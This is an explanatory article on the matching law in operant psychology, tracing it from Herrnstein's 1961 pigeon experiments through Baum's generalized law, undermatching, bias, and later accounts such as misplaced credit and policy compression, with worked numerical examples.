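# The matching law: how animals, people and learning algorithms divide their choices between competing rewards

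## What does it mean to choose between two rewards that are both on offer?

The matching law is a rule from experimental psychology about how animals, and sometimes people, divide their behavior between activities that bring rewards. Suppose a pigeon can peck at either of two buttons, and three quarters of its food comes from the left one. The law predicts that about three quarters of its pecks will go to the left one too. Richard Herrnstein, a psychologist at Harvard University, reported this for pigeons in 1961. Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues (2019), in *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, list rats, monkeys and humans among the species in which researchers have seen it since. If B1 and B2 are the numbers of responses an animal gives to options 1 and 2, and R1 and R2 are the numbers of rewards it gets from them, the law reads:

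B1 / (B1 + B2) = R1 / (R1 + R2)

How much this equation tells anyone about an animal depends heavily on how the experimenter arranges the rewards.

### The chamber and the reward

Most of the method comes from B. F. Skinner's pigeon laboratory at Harvard. Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, worked mainly with pigeons that pecked a key (a small disc) on the wall of a closed chamber. They wanted a response that the bird could make easily and repeat quickly for hours without tiring. They kept the birds below normal body weight and rewarded pecks with food. Behavior tends to become more frequent when food immediately follows it. When the behavior stops producing food, it tends to die away, which they called extinction.

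A reinforcer is any consequence that makes the response before it more frequent, so grain is a reinforcer for a hungry pigeon but may not be one for a full pigeon. Herrnstein (2008), in *Sobre a lei do efeito*, the Portuguese translation of his 1970 paper on the law of effect, pointed out that "reward" only names a class of events, while "reinforcement" implies what those events do to behavior. The word "reward" is adequate for most purposes.

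In *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response*, Herrnstein (1961) studied choice by putting two keys in the chamber, 4.5 inches apart and about 9 inches above the floor. The left key was red and the right key white. Only pecks with at least 15 grams of force counted, and each of these made a click. The reinforcer was four seconds' access to grain through an opening lower down in the same wall.

### Rewards that wait and rewards that don't

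In most experiments on choice, only some pecks bring food. The rule that determines which ones do is called a schedule of reinforcement, and two kinds matter most for the matching law.

On a variable-interval (VI) schedule, a reward becomes available after an unpredictable time and then waits until the next response collects it. VI 60 s means that the intervals average 60 seconds. For example, a bird has a left key on this schedule and a second key to its right. It has just finished eating, and the timer starts on a 40-second interval. The bird pecks left for 15 seconds, gets nothing, and moves to the right key. At 40 seconds a reward becomes available on the left, with no light or sound to signal it, and the timer stops. At 65 seconds the bird returns, and its first peck on the left key delivers grain. The timer then starts on the next interval, which might be 95 seconds. Steady pecking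 on the left would have brought the food 25 seconds earlier, but no sooner than that.

On a variable-ratio (VR) schedule, rewards depend on a count of responses instead of a timer. VR 25 means one reward per 25 responses on average, with the exact number varying unpredictably. In its simplest form, each peck has a 4% chance of producing food, regardless of what came before. Skinner called this schedule "the heart of all gambling devices and systems" in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 10* (2022).

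The difference matters when the bird leaves, because a timer keeps running while it is away and a counter does not. The rat experiments in *Nucleus accumbens core lesions retard instrumental learning and performance with delayed reinforcement* used a common form of interval schedule, in which a clock ticked once a second and each tick set up a reward with probability 1/x, where x was the average interval in seconds. On the same schedule with x at 60, the chance that food is waiting for a bird t seconds after its last peck is 1 − (59/60)^t.

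| Seconds since the last peck on this key | Chance that the next peck pays, VI 60 s | Chance that the next peck pays, VR 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 4% |
| 10 | 15% | 4% |
| 60 | 64% | 4% |
| 180 | 95% | 4% |

In trial-by-trial experiments, the chance that an option holds a reward also rises, but with each trial it goes unchosen rather than with time. *Bayesian deterministic decision making* describes a version in which an empty option receives a reward with some fixed probability at the start of each trial and keeps it until the subject chooses that option. Neuroscientists call an option with a reward waiting "baited". Iigaya and colleagues used such a task with monkeys, which chose between two colored targets by moving their eyes.

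The two schedules also differ in how much food extra pecks earn. On VR 25, doubling the number of pecks doubles the food. Herrnstein compared this to a casino, where the number of wins grows with the number of plays. On VI 60 s, pecking faster hardly increases the food once the bird pecks fast enough, because the timer limits how often a reward becomes available. A bird that pecks once a second and a bird that pecks every two seconds both collect nearly 60 rewards an hour, so each peck by the faster bird is less likely to be rewarded.

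### Two schedules at once

In concurrent schedules, two or more schedules run at the same time on different options, and the animal can switch between the options whenever it likes. Herrnstein's two VI schedules were independent, so food could be waiting on one key, both or neither, and collecting it from one key did not affect the other key's timer.

Suppose a bird can peck a left key on a VI 60 s schedule or a right key on a VI 180 s schedule. If it never leaves the left key, it can get at most 60 rewards an hour. If it makes a quick visit to the right key once a minute, each visit has a 28% chance of finding food, which adds about 17 rewards an hour. Each visit takes the bird away from the left key for a few seconds, but it loses almost nothing there because a reward that comes due waits until it returns. This is why Kubanek and Snyder (2015), in *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff*, call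 it sensible on such schedules to sample even a much poorer option now and then. How often the bird should switch is a harder question, and researchers have long argued over whether matching earns the most reward.

With VR 25 on the left and VR 50 on the right, the same habit loses rewards. Every hundred pecks that the bird moves to the right key earn two rewards on average, instead of the four they would have earned on the left. A reward on the right becomes no more likely while the bird pecks on the left, so nothing makes up the difference.

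On interval schedules, a reward may well become available on one key while the bird is pecking the other. The first peck after a switch is therefore rewarded unusually often, which strengthens the habit of switching. A bird that switches after nearly every peck will split its pecks close to evenly, however unequal the reward rates on the two keys are. Herrnstein regarded switching as a third response, which the food was accidentally reinforcing alongside pecking left and pecking right.

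His remedy was a changeover delay, which meant that no peck was rewarded for 1.5 seconds after each switch. A bird that switched from the left key to the right could not collect a reward already waiting there until the delay ended, and switching back sooner restarted the delay. The bird therefore had to peck a key at least twice after switching to it before it could eat. Experimenters still use changeover delays. The rats in *Lesions of the nucleus accumbens core modulate development of matching behavior* pressed two levers on VI 8 s and VI 72 s, with a three-second delay after each switch.

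### What goes into the equation

R1 and R2 are the rewards that the animal obtained, which can differ from the rewards that the experimenter programmed. Herrnstein noted that the stated value of a VI schedule is a minimum. The timer stops when a reward is ready and restarts only when the bird collects it, so a bird that responds slowly gets fewer rewards than programmed. In the example above, the schedules offer 60 and 20 rewards an hour, so the left key's programmed share is 75%. If the bird collects 57 on the left and 17 on the right, the left key's obtained share is 77%. The gap is small for an animal that responds often on both keys and very large for one that ignores a key, since it obtains no rewards there. Using obtained rewards also means that the animal's behavior affects both sides of the equation, which matters when interpreting the law as a claim about cause and effect.

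The experimenter has to make a similar decision about B1 and B2. Herrnstein counted pecks, but an experimenter could instead measure the time the animal spends at each option. The two measures agree only if the animal works at the same speed at both. A bird that spends 40 minutes on the left at one peck a second and 20 minutes on the right at two pecks a second makes 2,400 pecks on each key, an even split, but spends two thirds of its time on the left. This particular problem doesn't arise when an experiment consists of separate trials with one choice on each.

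The equation is also worth testing only when a bird pecks more often than it is rewarded. Every reward takes at least one peck to collect, so the number of pecks on a key can't be smaller than the number of rewards from it. Herrnstein worked out how much this restricts the way a bird can divide its pecks. Suppose a bird gets 30 rewards from each key in a session. If it pecks only 60 times in total, it must have pecked each key 30 times. With 120 pecks, the left key's share could be anywhere from 25% to 75%. At 100 pecks per reward, roughly the figure in his experiment, the share could be anywhere from 0.5% to 99.5%, so a share near 50% is evidence of how the bird chooses.

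### Income and return

The law is easier to understand if we distinguish income from return. The income from an option is the total reward the animal obtains from it in a session or an hour. The return, sometimes called the local reinforcement rate, is the reward it obtains per response made to that option, or per unit of time spent there. A bird that pecks the left key 200 times for 20 rewards and the right key 100 times for 10 gets twice the income from the left key but the same return from both, one reward per ten pecks.

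That bird is matching. It gave the left key two thirds of its pecks and got two thirds of its food there. The link holds in general, because cross-multiplying the matching equation gives B1 × R2 = B2 × R1, and dividing through by B1 × B2 gives

R1 / B1 = R2 / B2

which is to say that the returns are equal. Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, state the law in this form for any number of options, and they restrict it to options that the subject chooses sufficiently often. An option that the animal never chooses has no return to compare.

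Suppose the right key had given 16 rewards for its 100 pecks. The bird would then get 0.10 rewards per peck on the left and 0.16 on the right. It would not be matching, because 67% of its pecks went to the left key, which supplied only 56% of its food. On VI schedules, it could match by moving some pecks to the right key. The number of rewards from each key would barely change, so with about 167 pecks on the left and 133 on the right, both keys would return about 0.12 rewards per peck.

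On VR schedules, the bird cannot equalize the two returns by changing how it divides its pecks, because VR 25 always returns 0.04 rewards per peck and VR 50 always returns 0.02. It can satisfy the matching law only by giving all its responses to one key, which is called exclusive preference.

### Matching is different from probability matching

Sakai and Fukai warn against confusing the matching law with probability matching, which means choosing each option with a frequency equal to its chance of giving a reward. Kharratzadeh and Shultz (2015), in *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, mention many experiments in which people matched probabilities when they could have done better by always choosing the option more likely to give a reward.

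Let option 1 pay on 70% of the occasions when a person chooses it and option 2 on 30%, with nothing waiting and nothing accumulating. These are fixed chances, as on VR schedules. A probability matcher chooses option 1 on 70% of trials and option 2 on 30%, and earns on average

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58

rewards per choice. Someone who always chooses option 1 earns 0.7.

The probability matcher also breaks the matching law. Option 1 provides 0.49 of the 0.58 rewards earned per choice, which is 84% of the income from 70% of the choices. In other words, the returns are unequal, at 0.7 rewards per choice from option 1 and 0.3 from option 2. The person who always takes option 1 satisfies the law, but only trivially, because that option gets 100% of the choices and provides 100% of the rewards. Someone who always took option 2 would satisfy it equally well and earn less than half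 as much.

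## What did Herrnstein find in 1961?

In an experiment Herrnstein published in 1958, a pigeon got food only after pecking each of two keys a minimum number of times. Its pecks on each key came out close to that minimum, so he could control how the bird divided them. For the 1961 experiment, he dropped the requirement, varied how often pecking each key produced food, and let the birds divide their pecks themselves.

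### The design

Herrnstein used three adult male pigeons that had never taken part in an experiment, and kept them at 80% of their weight when fed freely. In two preliminary sessions, he rewarded a peck only if the previous reward had come from the other key. The birds were soon alternating between the keys almost perfectly, so they started the main experiment with a strong habit of switching.

He then put each key on its own VI schedule, using four pairs of average intervals. Within each pair, the two keys together offered one reward every 1.5 minutes on average. Reward rates add up, so the two intervals x and y had to satisfy

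1/x + 1/y = 1/1.5

For example, a VI 3-minute schedule offers 20 rewards an hour, so two of them offer 40. A VI 2.25-minute schedule offers 26.7 and a VI 4.5-minute schedule offers 13.3, which also add up to 40. The pairs differed only in how they split the rewards between the keys.

| Average intervals on the two keys (minutes) | Rewards offered per hour | Richer key's share | Birds tested with the changeover delay |
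|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 and 20 | 50% | 3 |
| 2.25 and 4.5 | 26.7 and 13.3 | 67% | 3 |
| 1.8 and 9 | 33.3 and 6.7 | 83% | 2 |
| 1.5 and extinction | 40 and 0 | 100% | 2 |

A session ended after 60 rewards, which took about 90 minutes. The birds spent 16 to 45 sessions on each condition, and Herrnstein analyzed only the last five. Pigeon 055 went through nine conditions in 281 sessions, or more than 400 hours in the chamber. Pigeon 641 went through only five and never saw the two most unequal pairs.

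Pigeons 055 and 231 also worked on the pair of 1.8-minute and 9-minute schedules, with the richer schedule sometimes on the left key and sometimes on the right. A bird that preferred the red key regardless of schedule would have pecked it more often than matching predicts in both arrangements.

### The match

For each condition with the 1.5-second changeover delay, Herrnstein plotted the left key's share of the pecks against its share of the rewards. If the birds matched exactly, every point would lie on the diagonal. The largest deviation from the diagonal was about 8%, and he saw no regular pattern in the deviations.

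This graph had only 14 points, and 12 of them came from two birds. Two of the 14 came from the condition with extinction on one key, where any bird that had learned which key gave no food would land near the diagonal. The other points are better evidence, because at roughly 100 pecks per reward, a bird could have split its pecks almost any way and still collected its food.

For Pigeons 055 and 231, Herrnstein also plotted pecks per hour on each key against rewards per hour from that key. The points fell close to a straight line through the origin, so a key that gave rewards twice as often got about twice as many pecks. The one exception was Pigeon 055's left key when it supplied all 40 rewards an hour.

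The birds also switched keys most often when both delivered food at the same rate, and less often as the two rates grew further apart. This trend was less regular than the matching relation, and it held only when the changeover delay was in force.

### What happened without the delay

Pigeons 055 and 641 also worked on the 2.25 and 4.5 pair with no changeover delay. The left key supplied about 66% of their rewards, but one bird gave it only 50% of its pecks and the other 56%. Both gaps between reward share and peck share were larger than any Herrnstein saw with the delay. Without the delay, the two birds switched keys far more often, and they switched at least as often on unequal schedules as on equal ones.

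Herrnstein thought that accidental rewards for switching keys, which even out a bird's pecks, were only part of the explanation. Without them, a bird should at best peck each key as it would if that key were the only one, and the single-key data he had did not predict matching.

So he proposed that the delay also makes a bird likely to stay, once it has switched, for at least as long as the delay lasts. On the poorer key, the bird then has to peck several times instead of once before it can eat, so it visits less. On the richer key, every visit now brings a run of pecks. The delay therefore pushes low rates of pecking lower and high rates higher. Herrnstein called this effect "intuitively, if not scientifically, obvious" and suggested that moving the keys further apart might do the same.

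Herrnstein saw that this explanation raised a problem. If a delay of 1.5 seconds brings the birds up to matching, a longer one might make them give the richer key more than its share. Exact matching might then be an accident of the delay he chose, which was the only one he tested. He said that if a broad range of delays all produced approximately perfect matching, the two-key method would be a good way to measure the strength of a response.

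The order of the conditions also leaves some doubt about how much of the improvement came from the delay. Soon after being trained to alternate, the two birds spent 18 and 16 sessions on the unequal schedules without the delay. They then spent 43 and 45 sessions on the same schedules with it. Some of the improvement could have come from practice, or from the habit of alternating wearing off. The evidence that the delay affected switching is stronger, because both birds worked on equal schedules without the delay at the start and again after a long period with it.

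### Herrnstein's first explanation

It is tempting to read the graph as showing that a pigeon compares the two keys and divides its effort accordingly. Herrnstein proposed something simpler. Suppose that the rate of pecking on a key, p, is proportional to the rate of eating from that key, e:

p = ke

The constant k is the same for both keys. Writing out the left key's share of the pecks then gives

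p1 / (p1 + p2) = ke1 / (ke1 + ke2) = e1 / (e1 + e2)

and k cancels. With k at 100 pecks per reward, a bird that gets 26.7 rewards an hour on the left and 13.3 on the right pecks about 2,670 times on the left and 1,330 times on the right, or two thirds on the left. On this account, the bird matches without comparing anything. It responds to each key as if the other were not there, and the matching appears when someone divides one total by the other.

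Skinner had published a small amount of data in 1938 that fit the same rule. Total responses divided by rewarded responses stayed constant when he changed the length of the interval. That ratio is p/e, so a constant ratio gives the same equation.

But if pecking were related to food this simply, experiments with a single key should have shown it long before. Herrnstein replotted data from three of them, two with rats and one, from his own doctoral thesis, with pigeons. Response rates rose with reward rates, but the curves flattened as rewards became more frequent. A limit on how fast an animal can respond might explain the flattening, but not why the curves still showed some responding when extended back to zero food.

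A rule of that form doesn't produce matching. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bird pecks each key 1,000 times an hour, plus 50 times for each reward that key gives per hour. On the 2.25- and 4.5-minute pair, it would peck the richer key about 2,330 times an hour and the poorer one about 1,670 times. The richer key would get 58% of the pecks, but matching requires 67%. This is close to what the two birds did without the changeover delay.

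Herrnstein also looked at a 1958 experiment by J. D. Findley that resembled his own. Findley's pigeons pecked one key for food, and could peck a second key to change the first key's color and VI schedule. Only one of the four birds gave a straight line through the origin. For two of the birds, Findley kept one color's schedule fixed at an average of 6 minutes and varied the other's. Their pecking on the fixed color still changed, which was also a problem for the idea of independent keys.

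### Do the two keys really act independently?

Herrnstein's design could not answer this, because he had held the total number of rewards constant. Charles Catania, who was also working at Harvard, tested it with pigeons on two independent VI schedules. In Catania (1963), *Concurrent performances*, the rate of pecking on one key depended on the food from both. With B1 as the rate of pecking on key 1, R1 and R2 as the rates of reward, and K as a constant for each bird, his equation was

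B1 = K × R1 / (R1 + R2)^(5/6)

Herrnstein worked out K for a bird from one series of schedules, and the equation then predicted how fast that bird would peck in a second series.

If each key delivers 20 rewards an hour and the experimenter then turns off the food on key 2 but leaves key 1 unchanged, p = ke predicts that the pecking rate on key 1 will not change. Catania's equation predicts that it will rise by about 78%, because the denominator falls from 40^(5/6) to 20^(5/6).

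Matching still holds when the keys interact this way, because the equation for key 2 has the same K and the same denominator, and dividing one equation by the other leaves B1/B2 = R1/R2. The equation also explains why Herrnstein found straight lines. In his experiment, R1 + R2 was always 40 an hour, which makes the denominator constant and turns the equation into p = ke. He would have found straight lines whether the keys were independent or interacted in Catania's way.

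The matching relation lasted longer than Herrnstein's first explanation for it. He later based his formula for a single response on the idea that food from other sources affects how hard an animal works at any one activity.

### Larger rewards and later rewards

In the 1961 experiment, the two keys differed only in how often they delivered rewards. If the birds were responding to how good each key was, other differences between the rewards should also affect how they divided their pecks.

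In a second 1963 paper with the same main title, Catania varied the size of the reward by changing how long a bird could eat. With one key on a VI schedule, changing the eating time from 3 to 6 seconds made little difference to how fast the birds pecked. With two keys on independent VI schedules, the rate of pecking on each key was directly proportional to its eating time. If one key gave 6 seconds of access to grain and the other gave 3, the first would get two thirds of the pecks.

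A pigeon with one key pecks at about the same speed for a small meal as for a large one, but when it has two keys, its choices show how it values the meals. Herrnstein had found the same contrast with reward frequency. This is a good reason to study reward through choice rather than through the speed of one response. However, eating time is only an approximate measure of the amount eaten, because a bird may not eat twice as much grain in twice the time.

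For delay, Chung and Herrnstein (1967), in *Choice and delay of reinforcement*, gave pigeons two keys with equal schedules and irregular intervals, then made the birds wait for the food after the peck that earned it. They varied the length of the wait. They defined the immediacy of a reward as one divided by its delay, so a reward that comes after 8 seconds has an immediacy of 1/8. They reported that each key's share of the pecks matched its share of the immediacy. With delays of 8 seconds on the left and 16 on the right, the left key's share should be

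(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/16) = 2/3

Under the reciprocal rule, only the ratio of the delays matters, so delays of 2 and 4 seconds should produce the same share as any other pair with that ratio. Later researchers went back to these data and concluded that preference for the shorter delay grew as both delays got longer, even when the ratio stayed the same. Delay did affect the birds' choices, but the reciprocal rule was probably wrong.

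These findings suggest a more general law, in which the ratio of responses equals the product of the ratios for frequency, amount and immediacy. With A for amount and D for delay,

B1/B2 = (R1/R2) × (A1/A2) × (D2/D1)

A key that delivered food twice as often but half as much each time would then draw half of the pecks. The experiments just described do not establish this, because each tested only one feature of the reward. Multiplying the features is an extra assumption. If it holds, an experimenter could use it to measure how much delay a bird will accept for a larger meal.

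### Standing instead of pecking

Most of what animals do is harder to count than a brief act like a peck. In *Choice as time allocation*, Baum and Rachlin (1969) removed the keys and rewarded pigeons for standing on one side of a chamber or the other. Each side had its own VI schedule, and the two schedules ran concurrently. They measured the time each bird spent on each side.

The ratio of the times was directly proportional to the ratio of the rewards. It was not equal to it, because every bird spent somewhat more time on the right than the rewards justified. With T1 and T2 for time on the left and right, the result was

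T1/T2 = b × (R1/R2)

with b below 1 for all the pigeons. Suppose b is 0.8. When the two sides pay equally, the bird spends 44% of its time on the left instead of 50%. When the left side pays three times as often, it spends 71% of its time there instead of 75%. The bird's time still follows the rewards in exact proportion, with the same lean to the right throughout.

Whether this counts as matching depends on how strictly one reads the law. Baum and Rachlin called it biased matching, and the constant b became one of the two standard ways of describing departures from the exact rule. The experiment also widened the law considerably. Pecks and footsteps have no common unit, but every activity takes time, so in principle the same equation can describe an animal's choice between very different activities.

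### Pigeons at a window

All of these birds lived in a laboratory, ate a diet the experimenters controlled, and chose alone. William Baum wanted to know whether wild pigeons would choose the same way, and he published the result in *Science* in 1974. According to Aubrey Daniels' *Foraging in Lab and Life*, he put a metal panel in his window with two keys and a device that delivered small amounts of grain. Pigeons came and pecked, and any bird could use either key. Baum kept the grain supply full, recorded the total pecks on each key and changed the reward rates from time to time. The flock's pecks matched the rewards, much as single birds' pecks had in the laboratory.

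This shows that matching does not need a hungry, isolated bird in a closed box. It is weaker evidence of how any one bird behaved, because Baum added up the pecks of all of them. Suppose four equally busy birds visit a panel where the left key supplies three quarters of the food. If three of them peck only the left key and the fourth pecks only the right, the flock gives 75% of its pecks to the left key and matches perfectly, even though no bird divides its pecks between the keys.

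*Group choice* (1998), a study of competition and travel in a flock of pigeons, found no consistency in individual birds' preferences and switching, either between birds or within the same bird over time. The flock's distribution in no way paralleled its members' behavior. Ecologists describe such cases with the ideal free distribution, under which competing animals spread themselves over feeding places in proportion to the food available. A flock could follow that rule because its members avoid crowded places, even if no individual followed Herrnstein's matching law.

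Tests on single animals avoid this problem, and researchers have since run them on species only distantly related to pigeons. *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila* describes an experiment in which fruit flies chose between two odors over three blocks of 80 trials. Each odor had its own chance of becoming baited with a reward, and these chances changed only between blocks. Individual flies followed Herrnstein's law, shifting their choices as the rewards shifted.

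## How exact is the law, and what would count against it?

Baum and Rachlin's pigeons spent too much time on the right side of their chamber, and two of Herrnstein's birds fell well short of matching when he ran them without a changeover delay. Such departures are common, but they are also regular enough to describe. In 1974 William Baum added two numbers to Herrnstein's equation to capture them, and most researchers now use his version, the generalized matching law:

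log(B1/B2) = a log(R1/R2) + log b

Here a is sensitivity, or how strongly the choice ratio follows the reward ratio, and b is bias, a constant preference for one option that the rewards don't explain. If both equal 1, the equation turns back into Herrnstein's. Without logarithms, it reads

B1/B2 = b × (R1/R2)^a

### The law as a straight line

On a plot of the logarithm of the choice ratio against the logarithm of the reward ratio, the generalized law is a straight line. Its slope is a, and its height is log b where the two options give equal rewards. Logarithms treat the two options symmetrically. Ratios of 9:1 and 1:9 are 9 and 0.11 as plain numbers, but their base-10 logarithms are 0.95 and −0.95.

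A slope below 1 is called undermatching. Suppose the left key supplies nine rewards for every one from the right, and a bird's slope is 0.8 with no bias. The bird then pecks left 9^0.8, or about 5.8, times for every peck on the right. That is 85% of its pecks, instead of the 90% that matching predicts. Each peck on the left earns about 1.55 times as many rewards as a peck on the right, so the bird could earn more per peck on the left but still pecks right more than the law predicts. A slope above 1 is called overmatching, where the bird pecks the less rewarding key less than the law predicts.

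Undermatching shifts choices toward an even split, so it has no effect when both keys give equal rewards. Bias shifts choices toward the same key on every schedule. Their separate and combined effects on the left key's share of the pecks are as follows.

| Left key's share of the rewards | Exact matching | a = 0.8, b = 1 | a = 1, b = 1.5 | a = 0.8, b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 85% | 93% | 90% |
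| 75% | 75% | 71% | 82% | 78% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| 25% | 25% | 29% | 33% | 38% |
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 14% | 21% |

A bird with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a bias of 1.5 gives the left key 90% of its pecks when that key supplies 90% of the food. An experimenter who ran only this condition would report perfect matching. When the experimenter reverses the schedules, the same bird gives the left key 21% of its pecks instead of the 10% that matching predicts.

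A single condition cannot separate sensitivity from bias because it gives one equation with two unknowns. A sensitivity of 0.6 with a bias of 2.3 would also produce about 90% on the first schedule. With both conditions, the experimenter can solve for each. The logarithms of the two choice ratios are 0.94 and −0.59. Their average, 0.18, is the logarithm of the bias, which is therefore 1.5. Half the distance between them is 0.76, and dividing that by 0.95, the logarithm of the reward ratio, gives a sensitivity of 0.8.

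### How large the departures are

Baum reviewed the evidence in 1979, using 103 sets of data from 23 studies. Almost all lay close to a straight line, but the slope was often not 1. It tended to be below 1 when experimenters counted responses. When they measured time, it fell on both sides of 1, most often near it. Baum suggested treating any slope between 0.90 and 1.11 as a good approximation to matching. Critics objected to a fixed range because a slope of 0.92 from precise data might be a real departure from matching, while 0.85 from noisy data might not be. They preferred to calculate a confidence interval for each experiment.

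*Contingency Discriminability, Matching, and Bias in the Concurrent-Schedule Responding of Possums* (Bron, Sumpter and colleagues, 2003) reports that undermatching is the most common result, usually with a sensitivity of around 0.8. The species that show it include people, cows, goats, horses, rats, hens and pigeons. It also appears in newer procedures. In *A Free-Operant Reward-Tracking Paradigm to Study Neural Mechanisms*, three rats worked on five pairs of schedules for three days each. They adjusted quickly and came close to matching, but still departed systematically from the strict equation.

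Bron and her colleagues had brushtail possums press two levers for barley mixed with carob chips, with a two-second changeover delay. When both levers gave the same food, the possums' sensitivity averaged 0.51 for presses (individual values 0.36 to 0.63) and 0.96 for time (0.64 to 1.13). The same sessions could therefore be reported as severe undermatching or as close to matching, depending on whether one counts presses or time.

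Much of the undermatching in presses came from the delay. Presses made during the delay hardly followed the rewards, with an average slope of 0.04, while presses made after it had a slope of 0.77. A possum switches to the left lever about as often as to the right, so it makes about the same number of delay presses on each. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a possum makes 400 delay presses on each lever, and that its presses after the delay perfectly match a 9:1 reward ratio, with 1,800 on the left and 200 on the right. Its totals are 2,200 and 600, or 3.7:1, which gives a sensitivity of 0.59.

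Several researchers have argued for counting only the responses after the delay when measuring an animal's preferences. This is reasonable, but it makes the size of the departure from the law depend partly on which responses researchers choose to count.

When both levers gave the same food, the straight lines fitted to the possums' presses explained about 96% of the variance on average. But each line had only four points, and two of those came from the same pair of equal schedules. A line with an adjustable slope and height will nearly always pass close to so few points. A line can also fit well without having a slope of 1, and these had an average slope of about 0.5.

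### Bias as a measure of preference

If b stands for a constant preference, an experimenter should be able to create one by making the options differ in something other than how often they deliver rewards, such as the response they require. In *Bias and Undermatching in Concurrent Chain-Pull Bar-Press Performance*, White (1979) rewarded two rats on one schedule for pressing a bar and on another for pulling a chain. The rats showed a clear bias toward the bar and strong undermatching.

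Food can also create bias, and researchers have used it to find out what animals like. But an animal may also prefer one side, so the possum experiment ran each pair of foods twice on equal schedules, swapping the sides. Suppose a possum likes barley twice as much as coconut and also favors the left side by a factor of 1.2. With barley on the left, it presses left 2.4 times for every press on the right. With barley on the right, that ratio falls to 0.6. Dividing 2.4 by 0.6 and taking the square root gives 2, the preference for barley. Multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root gives 1.2, the preference for the left side.

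The possums treated Coco Pops much like the barley mixture. They were biased against coconut and against barley with 4% or 6% salt, but adding 2% salt to the barley made little difference. Bron and colleagues had a practical reason for the study: possums are a serious pest in New Zealand, and researchers thought that knowing more about their behavior would help control them.

Bias can also come from the schedules. Rider, in *Concurrent fixed-interval variable-ratio schedules and the matching relation*, gave five rats a choice between a VR schedule and a fixed-interval one, which rewarded the first response after a set time. All five undermatched and favored the VR schedule more than its rewards justified. A value of b other than 1 shows that something favors one option, but not what it is.

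### Why animals undermatch

If accidental rewards for switching were the main cause of undermatching, as Herrnstein's explanation suggests, longer changeover delays should remove it. Wearden and Burgess reviewed newer studies in 1982 and concluded that the delay seemed to have little effect on the degree of undermatching. Comparisons between these studies are rough because they differ in many other ways. Even so, accidental rewards for switching can't easily explain why animals undermatch with a delay in force, as the possums did.

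Davison and Jenkins suggested in 1985 that animals are not always sure which response produced the food. Their equation follows if a bird credits a fraction p of each key's rewards to the other key and then matches to the rewards as it has credited them. The left key seems to supply (1 − p)R1 + pR2, and the right key (1 − p)R2 + pR1. Dividing both by p and writing d for (1 − p)/p gives

B1/B2 = b × (dR1 + R2) / (dR2 + R1)

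If the bird credits half of the rewards to the wrong key, d is 1 and its choices don't depend on the rewards. If it makes no mistakes, d is infinite and it matches. Davison and Jenkins preferred d to a because d offers an explanation for undermatching, while a, the "sensitivity", only describes it.

Baum, Schwendiman and Bell (1999), in *Choice, Contingency Discrimination, and Foraging Theory*, proposed a different cause for the shallow slope. They trained four pigeons on eight or nine pairs of schedules, with reward ratios as extreme as 532 to 1. The birds stayed mostly on the richer key and made brief visits of roughly constant length to the poorer one, but they made these visits more often than strict matching predicts. When the experimenters compared the richer key with the poorer one, instead of the left with the right, the slope was about 1, with a bias toward the poorer key. On this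 account, the data fall on two parallel lines, one for when the left key is richer and one for when the right key is, and a single line fitted through both has a slope that is too shallow.

Each account can explain a choice ratio of 5.8:1 when the reward ratio is 9:1. The generalized law does so with a sensitivity of 0.8, Davison and Jenkins's account with a d of 16, and Baum and colleagues' account with a bias of 0.64 against the richer key. With those values fixed, the accounts predict very different choice ratios on more extreme schedules.

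| Reward ratio | Generalized law | Misplaced credit | Too many visits to the poorer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3:1 | 2.4:1 | 2.6:1 | 1.9:1 |
| 9:1 | 5.8:1 | 5.8:1 | 5.8:1 |
| 100:1 | 40:1 | 14:1 | 64:1 |
| 532:1 | 152:1 | 16:1 | 343:1 |

If an unbiased bird credits some rewards to the wrong key, its choice ratio can't exceed d, however rich the better key becomes. The line therefore bends at both ends into a stretched S. Experiments need extreme schedules to detect the bend, and most keep the reward ratio between 1:10 and 10:1.

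Davison and Jones tested pigeons beyond that range in 1995 and found that choices at the extremes were less sensitive to the rewards, as misplaced credit predicts. But their birds had to tell the two schedules apart by brightness. Baum and colleagues used ordinary left and right keys, found no S-shaped curve, and concluded that the confusable lights had caused the earlier result. They accepted Davison and Jenkins's explanation for experiments with alternatives that are hard to tell apart.

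Bron and colleagues used choices on the five moderate schedules in the 1995 data to predict choices on the extreme ones. The generalized law's predictions were too extreme and the misplaced-credit equation's were not extreme enough, so the result doesn't favor either equation.

Other possum results also conflict with the misplaced-credit explanation. If confusion about the source of the food causes undermatching, delivering two different foods from separate openings should reduce that confusion, but d did not rise consistently when one of the foods was salted. The equation also cannot describe overmatching. Where a possum's sensitivity to time was above 1, the best-fitting d was negative, which has no meaning as a measure of confusion. Davison and Jenkins had suggested that such cases were chance variation, or that switching acts as a punishment because the animal loses rewards by doing it.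 Bron and colleagues tried a version with an extra number for the rewards lost per minute by switching, but the best-fitting value for one possum was about minus 1.9 million.

An animal might credit every reward correctly but sometimes choose at random. If it picks between the keys with equal odds on a share 2p of its choices and matches on the rest, it divides its choices exactly as Davison and Jenkins's equation predicts for an unbiased animal. A d of 16 could therefore mean that the animal credits 6% of its rewards to the wrong key, or that it chooses at random 12% of the time. Overall totals can't distinguish the two. Mice and monkeys undermatched to very different degrees in *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward*, and the possible causes include crediting rewards to the wrong option, choosing at random and failing to notice which option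 is better.

A newer explanation is that undermatching saves mental effort. It uses a measure called policy complexity, the average number of bits of information that the situation gives about the choice. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* describes the underlying assumption that an agent has a limited capacity and must make its choices depend less on the situation when it reaches that limit.

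For example, suppose that the left option is richer in half of the sessions and the right option in the other half, always by 9:1. An animal that splits its choices 90 to 10 in favor of the richer option has a policy complexity of 0.53 bits. One that splits them 85 to 15 needs 0.39 bits, and one that splits them evenly needs none. On this view, the undermatching animal gives up some accuracy in exchange for a simpler policy. The conference talk *Policy compression* applied the idea to undermatching. Bilal Bari and Samuel Gershman developed the argument in 2023 and claimed that an animal with limited capacity can match or undermatch but can't overmatch.

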